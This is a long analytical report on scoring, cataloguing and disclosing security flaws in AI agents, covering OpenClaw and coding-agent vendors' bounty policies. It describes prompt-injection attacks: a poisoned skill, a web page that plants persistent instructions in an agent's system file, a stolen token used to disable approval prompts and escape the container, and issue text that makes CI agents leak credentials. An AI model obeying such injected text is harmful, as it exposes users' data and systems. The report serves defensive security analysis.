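Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole test twice, and 6.5 per cent of the combinations of model, attack and framework changed verdict. If each combination had the same 23 per cent chance of success, about 35 per cent would have changed. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between the combinations, and a report can record the model, attack and framework. Chance also had some effect, because up to one successful attack in seven failed when repeated. This estimate assumes that about half the changes were from success to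 failure, which must be so because the overall success rate hardly moved between the runs.

### Where a success rate could go in CVSS

In CVSS 3.1, the Attack Complexity metric is the obvious place to record that an attack works only some of the time. Microsoft rated EchoLeak "Low", which according to FIRST means that an attacker can expect "repeatable success". "High" covers attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control, and a model's unpredictability could count as one. Changing only this rating to "High" would lower EchoLeak's score from 9.3 to 7.5. NVD also scores it 7.5, but for a different reason.

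In CVSS 4.0, Attack Complexity does not concern the number of attempts, so analysts can't use it to record that an attack works only some of the time. A new input, Attack Requirements, is set to "Present" for attacks that depend on conditions during execution and may need several tries. FIRST's example is a race condition, where the attacker must act in the brief interval between two steps of a program. An injection that works occasionally is similar enough that an analyst could choose "Present". But the input has only two values, so an attack that works nine times in ten could get the same value as one that works once in a hundred.

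Multiplying the severity score by the success rate can understate the risk, because an attacker who can send one email can usually send twenty. If each email had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The attempts may not be independent, since a model that rejects a message once will often reject it again, but the attacker can also reword the message. A low success rate in a short test is therefore a weak reason to postpone a repair. The rate is more useful when reported separately from the score, along with the number of trials.

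### A scoring system for agents

OWASP has proposed a separate formula, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March, and Spektion (2026) still listed that version in the middle of the year. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for what the agent can do:

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

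uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The ten factors include autonomy, tools, memory across sessions, unpredictable behaviour and contact with other agents. An assessor scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

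In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of a long-running assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS base score is only 2.1. The factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 and the final score is 7.1. OWASP treats such a large uplift as a sign that the owner should restrict the agent, because patching the underlying flaw would change little. This is good advice for the price-list leak, and a CVSS base score would not have led to it.

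AIVSS has a serious problem as a way of ranking flaws, though, because it makes nearly all of them urgent. Under CVSS alone, three of OWASP's ten examples are Critical, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low. After the AIVSS uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. This gives a team less to go on when deciding what to fix first, especially since OWASP also tells users to ignore decimal differences within a band.

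AIVSS can also give a less reliable attack a higher score. Its formula doesn't include the attack's success rate, but it does include a factor for unpredictable behaviour. An agent that obeyed every injected instruction would be predictable and could get 0 for that factor, while one that obeyed occasionally could get 1. With a base score of 5, this would add about half a point to the less reliable attack. Unpredictability is still a problem for an owner who wants to test an agent.

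Some capabilities may count twice. In OWASP's first example, the agent's connection to internal development tools raises the CVSS score because it allows harm to subsequent systems, and the same tools then get a full point in the uplift.

Removing a capability, on the other hand, lowers the score only slightly. Suppose the correspondence agent has a flaw with a base score of 7, a factor sum of 7 and a threat multiplier of 0.97, which gives 9.0. If the company takes away all the agent's tools, the factor sum drops by one and the score by 0.3. Even if the assessor also applies the factor of 0.67 for strong defences, the score is still 5.9, although the agent can no longer send anything to anyone. An assessor could avoid this by recalculating the CVSS part for the restricted agent, but the examples don't show that step. OWASP calls the 0.67 floor provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations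 report their experience.

### Decisions instead of scores

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. In CISA's version, an analyst asks whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, whether the technical impact is partial or total, and how much the organisation's work or the public's well-being depends on the system. Together, the answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from tracking the flaw to acting immediately.

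CISA recorded no exploitation of EchoLeak, judged that the attack could be automated, and rated its technical impact as total. These answers are in the public CVE record, but each organisation has to answer the last question itself. A law firm whose Copilot can search every client file would answer differently from a shop that uses it to write advertisements, so the two may reach different decisions about the flaw.

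Asking whether an attack can be automated is also a more sensible way to account for low success rates than the other methods. An attacker who can send the same message to a thousand companies doesn't need it to work every time, and analysts can see this without estimating an exact rate.

The broad categories, however, are not necessarily more stable than scores. The change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA first recorded EchoLeak's impact as partial, on 11 June 2025, and had changed it to total by 14 June. For agents, a rating of "none" under exploitation may mean only that no victim has noticed an attack.

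The decisions mostly concern how soon to apply a fix. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers only had to decide whether to look for leaked data and whether Copilot should keep its access to sensitive files. CISA's four outcomes cover neither decision. OWASP is working on an SSVC approach for agents, to use together with AIVSS. This approach would be an improvement if its outcomes included removing a tool or requiring approval.

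### Fewer second opinions from NIST

All these methods need somebody to examine each flaw, and in the United States NIST's analysts have done much of that work for NVD. They added severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records, which they call enrichment. NIST (2026) announced on 15 April 2026 that it would enrich only priority records. Submissions had grown by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and the analysts fell behind even though they enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, as saying that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

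The Hacker News (2026) lists three groups of flaws that keep their priority: those listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, those in software the federal government uses, and those in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it. NVD still lists all other records, but marks them "Lowest Priority" and doesn't schedule them for immediate enrichment.

A widely used product such as Copilot will probably still qualify. A small MCP server or a new open-source agent framework often won't, unless a federal agency uses it or somebody catches an attacker exploiting it. Some of these might qualify as critical software, because the definition includes software designed to run with elevated privileges, and many agents have wide permissions. But the definition predates today's agents, and NIST would have to decide how to apply it to them.

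The missing product lists may matter more than the missing scores, because scanners can't use records with empty product fields, such as Windsurf's, until somebody fills them in. A low-priority flaw in an agent may also lack a severity score in both the original record and NVD.

NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own score when the CNA has already supplied one. Under this policy, EchoLeak might have had only Microsoft's 9.3, which was the higher of the two scores, so the change doesn't always favour suppliers. But customers who compared both scores could see that the result depended on whether Copilot was a separate system, and could decide that for their own set-up. With only one score, they would have had no sign that the question existed.

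Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record or add a second score, which it will do as resources allow. A company that depends on a little-known agent framework should probably do this and, in the meantime, work out its own score from the vector and a list of the agent's tools. NIST says that flaws marked "Lowest Priority" may still have a significant impact on the systems they affect, so the company should not take the label to mean that a flaw is minor.

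## One agent product, four incidents, four catalogues

OpenClaw is a free personal assistant that takes requests through chat services such as Telegram and Slack, and can run commands, edit files and browse the web from its user's computer. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), it came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot, was renamed twice in January 2026, and gained more than 100,000 stars on GitHub within weeks.

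On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four OpenClaw incidents dated between 25 January and 3 February. All four involve the same product within ten days, so any difference in how well the catalogues cover them comes mostly from the kind of attack.

### Four demonstrations in ten days

MITRE classifies all four incidents in ATLAS as exercises, meaning researchers carried them out. None was a known criminal attack, although the first two involved real users' installations.

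On 25 January, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly used the search engine Shodan to find hundreds of OpenClaw control pages that anyone on the internet could reach. Some required no login, and a badly configured proxy (a server that forwards requests) let O'Reilly past the login on others. The configuration files contained unencrypted keys and tokens for services such as Anthropic, Telegram and Slack. O'Reilly could also use an agent's chat window to ask the agent to run commands. On at least one installation, this gave full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran.

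A day later, O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on ClawdHub, a registry of OpenClaw skills. One of the skill's files, which the registry didn't display, contained a prompt injection that made the agent contact O'Reilly's server. In the first eight hours, 16 different users ran the skill, and all they got was a warning about using skills without reading them. MITRE's report mentions more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but O'Reilly had used a script to inflate the download counter.

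An attacker has also used the registry for a real attack. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a skill, supposedly for financial data, that had the agent tell its user to install a required program, which was malware. Because the user installed it by hand, OpenClaw's controls on the agent's commands did not apply.

The third incident, which ATLAS dates to 1 February, began with an ordinary programming mistake. OpenClaw's control page connects to a gateway, the program that directs the agent. The page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it, connected to that address without asking the user, and sent it an access token. Researchers at the security company DepthFirst showed that an attacker could get the token if the user clicked a malicious link once. The attacker could then turn off the approval prompts, move the agent out of its container and run commands on the user's computer.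 The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reports that widespread exploitation had not been confirmed.

The fourth attack, from 3 February, is HiddenLayer's demonstration of command and control, mentioned earlier. A user asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page, and text on the page imitated the markers that separate the user's messages from other content. The agent then ran a script that added HiddenLayer's instructions to a file OpenClaw loads with its system instructions, so HiddenLayer still controlled the agent in later conversations.

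### What the published mappings cover

The ATLAS column in the table below comes from MITRE's case studies. For the exposed control pages, the ATT&CK techniques come from links in ATLAS. PromptRiskDB, which copies the ATLAS data, shows one of these links, from the ATLAS technique for exploiting internet-facing systems to ATT&CK's T1190. For the one-click attack, the security company Hive Pro published its own list of ATT&CK techniques in *One Click to Compromise*.

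"None found" in the ATT&CK column means that nobody appears to have published a mapping for the steps that define the attack.

| Incident | ATT&CK | ATLAS | CWE | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed control pages | T1596 (searching technical databases), T1190 (exploiting a public-facing application) | AML.CS0048: 10 steps, including theft of credentials from the agent's configuration | None found | None found |
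| Poisoned skill | None found | AML.CS0049: 12 steps, including tool poisoning through instructions | None found | None found |
| One-click attack | T1566.002, T1204.001, T1528, T1059, T1071.001, T1102, T1068 | AML.CS0050: 9 steps, including changes to the agent's configuration and escape to the host | CWE-669 or CWE-668 | CVE-2026-25253 |
| Command and control | None found | AML.CS0051: 18 steps, including indirect prompt injection and control of the agent | None found | None found |

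The full ATLAS column is weak evidence that ATLAS covers agents well, because MITRE wrote the case studies and could add techniques to fit them. In the case of the exposed control pages, the last three steps are things O'Reilly could have done, such as impersonating users, so a count of techniques would mix what happened with what could have happened. In the same case, MITRE labels O'Reilly's typed requests as indirect prompt injection, although it describes O'Reilly as prompting the agent directly.

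Only the one-click attack has an entry in every column. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.8 and lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected. OpenClaw's version numbers appear to be dates, so the record seems to have come three days after the fix.

Hive Pro's list of ATT&CK techniques covers the malicious link and the stolen token well, but it has no technique for turning off the approval prompts, the part of the attack most specific to agents. The CWE labels are less helpful. MITRE's record lists CWE-669, for moving a resource incorrectly between "spheres" of control, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* lists CWE-668, for exposing a resource to the wrong sphere. Both apply to a token sent to a stranger, but a developer would learn more from advice to check the gateway's address before connecting.

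### What a defender loses with each blank

Owners get no patch alert for an incident that has no CVE number. Someone who installed every OpenClaw update could still have left a control page open to the internet, and a scanner that checks version numbers would find nothing wrong. The owner has to test from outside whether the page is reachable, close it, and replace every key in the configuration file. Anyone worried about the poisoned skill has to search for it by name, as users of postmark-mcp had to search for that package. For HiddenLayer's attack, owners have no fixed version to wait for.

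The project's rules help explain these blanks. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* excludes public internet exposure from the scope of vulnerability reporting, along with prompt injection that doesn't get past a security boundary. OpenClaw also treats an installed skill as a trusted source of instructions. Some flaws that an injection could exploit are in scope. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) describes one from July that let the model choose a local address to which OpenClaw would send its gateway credentials.

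This policy is easier to defend for HiddenLayer's attack than for the control pages, because O'Reilly got past the login on some of those pages. Either the owners had misconfigured their proxies or OpenClaw trusted proxies too readily. Nobody has published a CWE label for the case, and choosing one would have required deciding which explanation was right.

The poisoned skill is a clearer example of why a missing root cause matters. ATLAS lists Clawdbot as the target, but Anthropic's Claude Code ran the skill in ATLAS's account of the steps. Claude Code asked for permission before contacting O'Reilly's server, and users approved because the address resembled the registry's. The registry could display every file, the agent could trust skills less, and the approval prompt could give more detail. Without agreement on the weakness, each of the three developers can reasonably wait for the others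 to act.

When an attack isn't mapped to ATT&CK, a security team has no detection strategy to start from. Suwansathit and colleagues argued in April that ATT&CK had no equivalent for manipulating what a model reads. MITRE has since added Indirect Prompt Injection, but nobody appears to have applied it to HiddenLayer's attack. A team could still write its own rule, such as one that raises an alarm when anything changes the files that OpenClaw loads with its system instructions.

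ATLAS offered limited help with remedies at first. MITRE's February report listed the mitigations for three of the main steps in the one-click attack (malicious links, escape to the host and changes to an agent's configuration) as "Still Under Investigation", so the owner's best protection was the patch.

### Seven new techniques

MITRE says it discovered seven techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but its next sentence describes all the techniques as demonstrated or realized "elsewhere in the wild", which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. MITRE doesn't identify the seven in its report. ATLAS already contained many of the techniques in the report's table, such as prompt injection and sending data out through an agent's tools. Escape to Host was new to ATLAS, but ATT&CK had covered it for years. MITRE probably means that it added seven techniques to ATLAS. Those additions would be useful,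 but we can't tell much from them about how novel the attacks were.

Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, writes that the team deduced "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". In the current case studies, prompt injection and tool invocation each occur in three of the four incidents, and changes to the agent's configuration occur in two. But researchers, not adversaries, carried out all four attacks, and O'Reilly carried out two of them, so these counts reflect what a few people chose to test.

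### Trust, configuration and hundreds of ordinary flaws

MITRE concludes more broadly that the most dangerous exploits "may not be low-level bugs alone" but abuses of trust, configuration and autonomy. The four incidents fit this well. Even in the one-click attack, the bug only leaked the token, and the rest of the damage came from settings that anyone with the token could change.

At first sight, the hundreds of flaws reported in OpenClaw since then suggest the opposite. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April by the part of OpenClaw each one affected.

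| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Incoming messages from chat services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Passing the model's requests to tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

The poisoned skill and HiddenLayer's web page belong to the categories with 28 and 11 advisories, which together make up about a twelfth of the total. Most of the others concern mistakes that could occur in any program that checks identities or filters commands. For instance, if an owner allowed Nextcloud Talk messages from "alice", OpenClaw would accept them from anyone who changed their display name to "alice". The developers fixed this by making OpenClaw compare only permanent account identifiers.

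Ordinary flaws continued to appear into the summer. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 published advisories by 15 May and traces 472 of them to a specific code fix. Radical Notion, a site that compiles vulnerability data, has counted 680 OpenClaw CVE records. The most common weaknesses were incorrect or missing authorisation, requests that an attacker could redirect to other servers, and path traversal.

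CVE-2026-53825, a path traversal flaw that became public on 28 May, is typical. The copy of the record at GCVE (2026) gives the fixed version as 2026.4.7, so owners who relied on CVE data probably heard of the flaw about seven weeks after the fix. GCVE (2026) dates another record to 16 June. It concerns a configuration file that OpenClaw restored with overly broad permissions. The flaw affected only versions from 2026.4.23 until the next day's release. CISA recorded no exploitation of either flaw.

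These numbers don't refute MITRE's claim, which was about the most dangerous attacks, not the most frequently reported ones. The project's rules also keep many cases of exposure and prompt injection out of the advisories. Repeated mistakes also raise the total. Thirteen advisories came from relying on names that users could change, and all 77 about command rules came from the single assumption that OpenClaw could tell what a command would do from its text.

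*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) is a better check because it also includes 162 Reddit posts, which the project's rules couldn't filter out. These posts and 180 GitHub issues described 521 instances of weaknesses. Access control was again the largest group, at 35.3 per cent, and included both exposed interfaces and overly broad permissions. The Reddit posts show what users worried about, but they are a poor guide to actual attacks.

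In both collections, many of the ordinary flaws were in code that decides whom to trust and what an agent may do, so MITRE's distinction between bugs and abuses of trust is less sharp than it sounds. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute much of the problem to OpenClaw making these decisions separately in each part of the program. They also found three advisories, each rated Moderate or High, describing flaws that together let an attacker without an account run commands on the user's computer. A team that ranked the three by their individual scores could easily have postponed a fix that would have stopped the combined attack.

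There is little evidence of real attacks through either software flaws or abuse of trust. Radical Notion found that none of the 680 flaws were in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The fake financial skill was a real abuse of trust, but one case is too few to settle which danger is greater. Owners would still have had to vet their skills even if they had patched everything. If they had read MITRE's conclusion as a reason to patch less, they would have left hundreds of known flaws open.

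### The project's own threat model

The OpenClaw community also uses ATLAS in its draft threat model, which arranges 22 threats by ATLAS tactic. It gives top priority to direct prompt injection, malicious skills and credential theft, yet the project excludes most reports of prompt injection from its vulnerability process. This is consistent if the developers regard injection as a lasting danger with no single fix, but a researcher can demonstrate an injection attack without other owners getting an alert.

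The threat model is hard to compare with MITRE's case studies, even though both use ATLAS. It refers to nine techniques and the four case studies refer to 39, but only the two forms of prompt injection appear in both. The threat model files malicious skills under compromised AI software, as MITRE did in February, but MITRE now uses its newer entries for agent tools. The threat model also lists "Collection" as a technique, which is a tactic in ATLAS. A company that searched both documents by identifier would miss that they discuss poisoned skills.

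The threat model is still more practical for owners because it lists what remains unprotected. The registry now scans skills and requires publishers to have a GitHub account at least 14 days old. But nothing isolates an installed skill from the agent's privileges, and sandboxing skills is still only a recommendation.

How much a sandbox would help depends on the agent's other tools. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) models a developer who uses OpenClaw to answer customer email, a set-up much like the company's correspondence agent. A malicious customer sends a message that gets the agent to disclose other customers' records. The paper rates this risk at 9 (very high). Running commands in a container without network access leaves it at 9, because the mail tool works outside the container. Restricting email to permitted recipients and removing links that could carry data out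 together lower it to 3 (moderate). The likelihood of a successful injection stays high throughout.

These ratings are expert judgements rather than test results, but they suggest the owner should restrict recipients before relying on a sandbox. Van hamme and colleagues also modelled a failure with no attacker, in which the agent writes a faulty database command and corrupts customers' bookings. Restricting recipients wouldn't prevent that, but giving the agent read-only access to the database would.

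## How reports about agents are handled now

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make the correspondence agent send files to strangers, and wants the flaw fixed. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells whoever can repair the flaw and publishes the details after an agreed time. Someone who found a flaw in Drupal would tell Drupal, but an agent may involve four organisations: the developers of the model, the agent and the mail tool, and the company that uses them together. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI flaws often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to report and even to repair.

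### Whom to tell

In its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which pays for reports about the consumer versions of Copilot, Microsoft tells finders to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. For a contest on Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026, Microsoft also excluded flaws in user-created agents with an insecure design. If the company built its agent with Microsoft's tools on an OpenAI model, those terms would have let Microsoft decline to pay for this report and leave the company to deal with the problem.

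OpenAI pays for reports about hijacked agents only if the agents are its own products, such as ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI, 2026). The programme probably doesn't cover an agent that somebody else built on the same model. If a hijacked agent sends an email, the author of the mail tool can answer that the tool sent what the agent told it to send.

The finder can still report the flaw to the company, which could respond the same day by removing the agent's permission to send attachments. But the company may have no address for security reports, and telling it doesn't warn other companies with the same set-up. To warn them, the finder has to persuade one of the three suppliers that it is responsible for the flaw.

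GitHub divides responsibility in a similar way for its MCP server, which gives agents access to a user's projects. It treats the descriptions of the server's tools as "advisory metadata" for the agent's software. If an agent reads malicious text in a project and misuses a tool, GitHub counts that as prompt injection and pays nothing. It does want reports of cases where the server returns data that the user's credentials should not give access to. Reports about Copilot's chat extension for Visual Studio Code go to Microsoft, which owns GitHub but has a separate bounty programme.

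### What the companies accept

The table compares the policies. The Anthropic entry is based on its bounty rules of 7 May 2026. Anthropic closed its separate disclosure programme to new reports the same day (Anthropic, 2026). The Google entry is based on coverage of the AI bounty it launched in October 2025, including Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Microsoft last revised its Copilot rules on 7 April 2026, and GitHub's rules are undated.

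| Company | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks | Actions by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No special rule; every report needs a working demonstration | Excluded; a separate email address takes them | Getting past Claude Code's permission prompt counts, but new reports will probably be closed as duplicates during a larger repair |
| OpenAI | Accepted if an outsider's text hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time | Excluded, apart from occasional private campaigns | Accepted if the harm is plausible and material |
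| Google | Excluded if it only affects content | Excluded; users report them inside the product | Accepted if an attack changes a victim's account or data |
| Microsoft | Must affect the security of someone other than the attacker | Content problems go through a separate channel | Depends on the security impact |
| GitHub | Must show a concrete effect, such as exposing another project's data | No special rule | Accepted if the agent reaches beyond its assigned project or skips a required approval |

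The companies agree on the main point, that making a model say something odd earns no reward, while using it to reach another person's data usually does. A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* already made this distinction, accepting injections that influence decisions directly affecting other users. An injection like the one in the price-list leak would have a good chance of qualifying under any of the five policies if it were carried out against one of these companies' own agents.

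OpenAI's threshold is the most unusual rule. An injection that works 40 per cent of the time falls below it, although an attacker can make up for a low success rate by sending more messages. OpenAI doesn't specify how many trials a finder has to run. In ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 60 per cent would succeed fewer than five times about one time in six. The threshold saves staff from investigating attacks they can't reproduce, but a finder whose attack is close to it should run far more than ten trials and report the number.

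Microsoft's payments depend on how a flaw is classified. Its November 2024 severity table placed prompt injection under "inference manipulation" and rated it Critical if it stole another user's data without a click, or Important if the victim had to click something. The Copilot programme pays at most $8,000 for inference manipulation and up to $30,000 for code injection. A report that fits several categories gets the highest of their awards, so finders have a reason to describe a prompt injection by the conventional flaw it led to. Microsoft pays nothing for attacks that only reveal an assistant's hidden instructions, although VulnCheck issued a CVE number for this kind of flaw in the REMS case.

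Google pays its top reward, $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, according to a 2025 SecurityWeek report. It pays up to $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data.

GitHub's rules for its coding agent are the most specific. Anyone allowed to assign an issue to the agent can direct it, and GitHub expects that text in the issue will sometimes steer it, so it judges a report by whether the agent escaped the environment around its assigned project. This approach is close to David C's advice to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary software. The rule also gives people who find flaws a clear test, as long as the environment contains nothing an outsider would want to steal.

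Microsoft usually doesn't pay for types of flaw that it is already building broad protections against, and Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude Code's permission prompt. These rules keep the companies from paying many times for one problem. But someone who finds a new variant has little reason to report it while the problem is unfixed and users are most exposed.

### When the finder may publish

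Anthropic supports finders' right to publish, but asks them not to tell the public or any third party that a flaw exists until it has given written confirmation. Its policy sets no time limit for the confirmation and refers finders to the guidelines of HackerOne, the platform that runs the programme. The policy also lets finders report similar flaws to other companies. This is awkward when a flaw arises from a combination of products, because the policy, read literally, lets the finder tell another agent's maker about a similar flaw in that agent, but not tell a tool's author about the tool's part in the original flaw.

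OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to acknowledge reports within three business days. In its CVE policy of November 2025, OpenAI asks finders not to disclose a vulnerability while it works on a fix. It agrees on a disclosure timetable with them once a solution or "sufficient mitigation" is in place. For a bug in distributed software, the release of a patch marks the end of the wait fairly clearly, but prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so the wait ends when OpenAI considers its mitigation sufficient.

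### One finding, three companies

In October 2025 the security engineer Aonan Guan told Anthropic about a flaw in Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed changes to software for security problems. It runs on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs in response to events in a project. With Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, Guan then found the same weakness in Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three agents read text that outsiders could write, such as the title of a proposed change, in an environment that also held passwords and access keys. Instructions in the text could get the agent to reveal these credentials.

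Guan published the findings on 15 April 2026. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* report these outcomes:

| Product | Company's assessment | Payment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Critical, 9.4 | $100 | Blocked one command and updated the documentation |
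| Gemini CLI Action | Accepted | $1,337 | Added protective wording to the system instructions |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Known architectural limitation | $500 | None announced; GitHub was "actively exploring" restrictions |

Anthropic first asked whether the attack could reach more sensitive data. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Anthropic raised the score from 9.3 to 9.4 after Guan showed that it could, and paid him in November. The $100 payment seems low for a score of 9.4. Anthropic's current rules offer the same amount for reports that lead it to document a risk. They also treat flaws in GitHub Actions as "non-core" unless the flaws affect a core product. Those rules date from May 2026, so they may not explain a payment made six months earlier.

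GitHub initially closed the report, calling the problem a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had tried to keep these credentials from the agent. GitHub reopened the report and paid in March. GitHub already accepted that a model can be misled, so the evidence mattered because it shifted the argument to whether a specific protection had failed.

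Guan considers the fixes too narrow. Anthropic blocked one command instead of allowing only the tools a reviewer needs, and Guan writes that another command gives the same result. Google changed the wording but not the tools available to Gemini. Guan had not attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, so the claim that it would fail is a plausible prediction. A project's exposure also depended on its owner's settings. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from jobs started by pull requests from forks, but some owners override this. With Copilot, someone in the project also had to assign the attacker's issue to the agent.

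None of the three companies had assigned a CVE number or published a security advisory by the time Guan went public. The Next Web made the same complaint in its headline, *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Projects can pin an Action to a particular version, and Guan told Lyons that some users were still on a vulnerable version and might never find out.

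The companies did not answer Lyons's questions, so the only evidence of their reasons is what they told Guan. Anthropic said the reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Its documentation now says that people should use the reviewer only on trusted changes and should require a maintainer's approval before it runs on an outsider's changes. GitHub called the exposure a known consequence of how it runs the agent. Neither company said outright that this was why it published no advisory. Google accepted the report but has not publicly explained its silence.

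The warning in Anthropic's documentation is fair to new users, but it is a poor reason not to alert existing ones. Someone who installed the reviewer before the warning appeared had no reason to reread the documentation. The reviewer would also pass most of the CVE tests described earlier, because users ran it in their own projects, in identifiable versions, and it leaked credentials. GitHub has a better case for going without a CVE number, since it runs Copilot's environment itself and users had no version to update, though they might still have wanted to replace their keys.

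### Later flaws that did get numbers

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Novee presented other flaws in the coding agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Anthropic issued several patches and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316 to a flaw that began with a prompt injection and ended with an attacker running code. Anthropic therefore assigns CVE numbers to at least some flaws that involve prompt injection.

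Google rated its flaw 10.0, the highest possible score, and changed which files Gemini CLI trusts when nobody is there to approve its actions. VPNCentral's *Google fixes critical Gemini CLI flaw that could execute commands* dates Google's advisory to 24 April, nine days after Guan's post, and reports that it had no CVE number. Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) shows that Google Cloud published CVE-2026-12537 two months later, on 24 June. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) credits Elad Meged of Novee and Devansh Batham, so it is not a late record of Guan's finding.

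The record describes a malicious configuration file that could run commands before Gemini CLI's sandbox had started. This is conventional command injection, and users can install a fixed version. In the April case, by contrast, Google had only added wording to a prompt. Companies seem more willing to issue a CVE number when they have a specific code change to announce, although three products are too few to establish a pattern.

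For Codex, OpenAI separated the stages of its own automated jobs and documented that outsiders may have written a certain instruction file. Underhill mentions no CVE number. Novee warned that other organisations with similar jobs might still be vulnerable, and they would have to learn of the risk from the documentation or the press.

Rival companies also report flaws to one another. Microsoft's threat researchers found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action could expose a project's secrets when the agent processed untrusted material. Guan had described much the same danger.

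### More reports than people can check

The people who receive reports about agents are already under pressure from a rising number of vulnerability reports. AI tools that search code for flaws account for much of that pressure. The researcher Jerry Gamblin forecast 70,135 CVE records for 2026, up from 48,171 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

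At the CVE Program's forum on 30 July 2026, some participants described at least ten times as many reports as before. According to the CVE Program's notes, the main bottleneck was checking whether a flaw was real, whether somebody had already reported it and whether it deserved a CVE number. Ken Williams of Broadcom described companies that find a flaw themselves and then receive the same finding from outsiders months later.

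Unsound reports have become harder to recognise. Some cite files or functions that don't exist in the project, or contain invented evidence. Participants said obviously careless submissions were disappearing, but long, well-written reports could be just as wrong. A minority saw real improvement, especially in the demonstrations that accompany reports. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said models tend to inflate severity when someone asks them directly for a score, and do better if they assess each CVSS input separately.

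Larger companies can handle some of this with their own AI. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80 per cent of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them. Volunteer maintainers of open-source projects reported little relief. These accounts come from people who chose to attend, and the organisers treated their survey as a trial run, so the evidence is better for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

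Most of this concerns ordinary software, but reports about prompt injection are especially slow to check, partly because the reviewer may need to run the attack many times. The forum's participants complained of reports that ignore what a product is supposed to trust, and disputes over agent reports are often entirely about that question. GitHub presumably publishes its long list of ineligible Copilot reports to settle it in advance. Anthropic requires finders to validate every flaw themselves, and may close AI-written reports as "Not Applicable" if they are theoretical or wrong.

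Attackers can manipulate an AI that sorts the reports, just as Galinkin warned they can manipulate models that read threat reports. A sorting agent that could also close reports or read confidential ones would need the same restrictions as the correspondence agent.

Daniel Larson of CISA said it can be hard to decide who should assign a CVE number, particularly for flaws in abandoned projects or in components that several products share. Larson was concerned about the CNAs of last resort, which step in when no other CNA is responsible. They depend on suppliers to confirm technical details, and overloaded suppliers answer late. Agents built from several companies' components will probably add to these cases. The forum ended without clear agreement on how far the programme should change.

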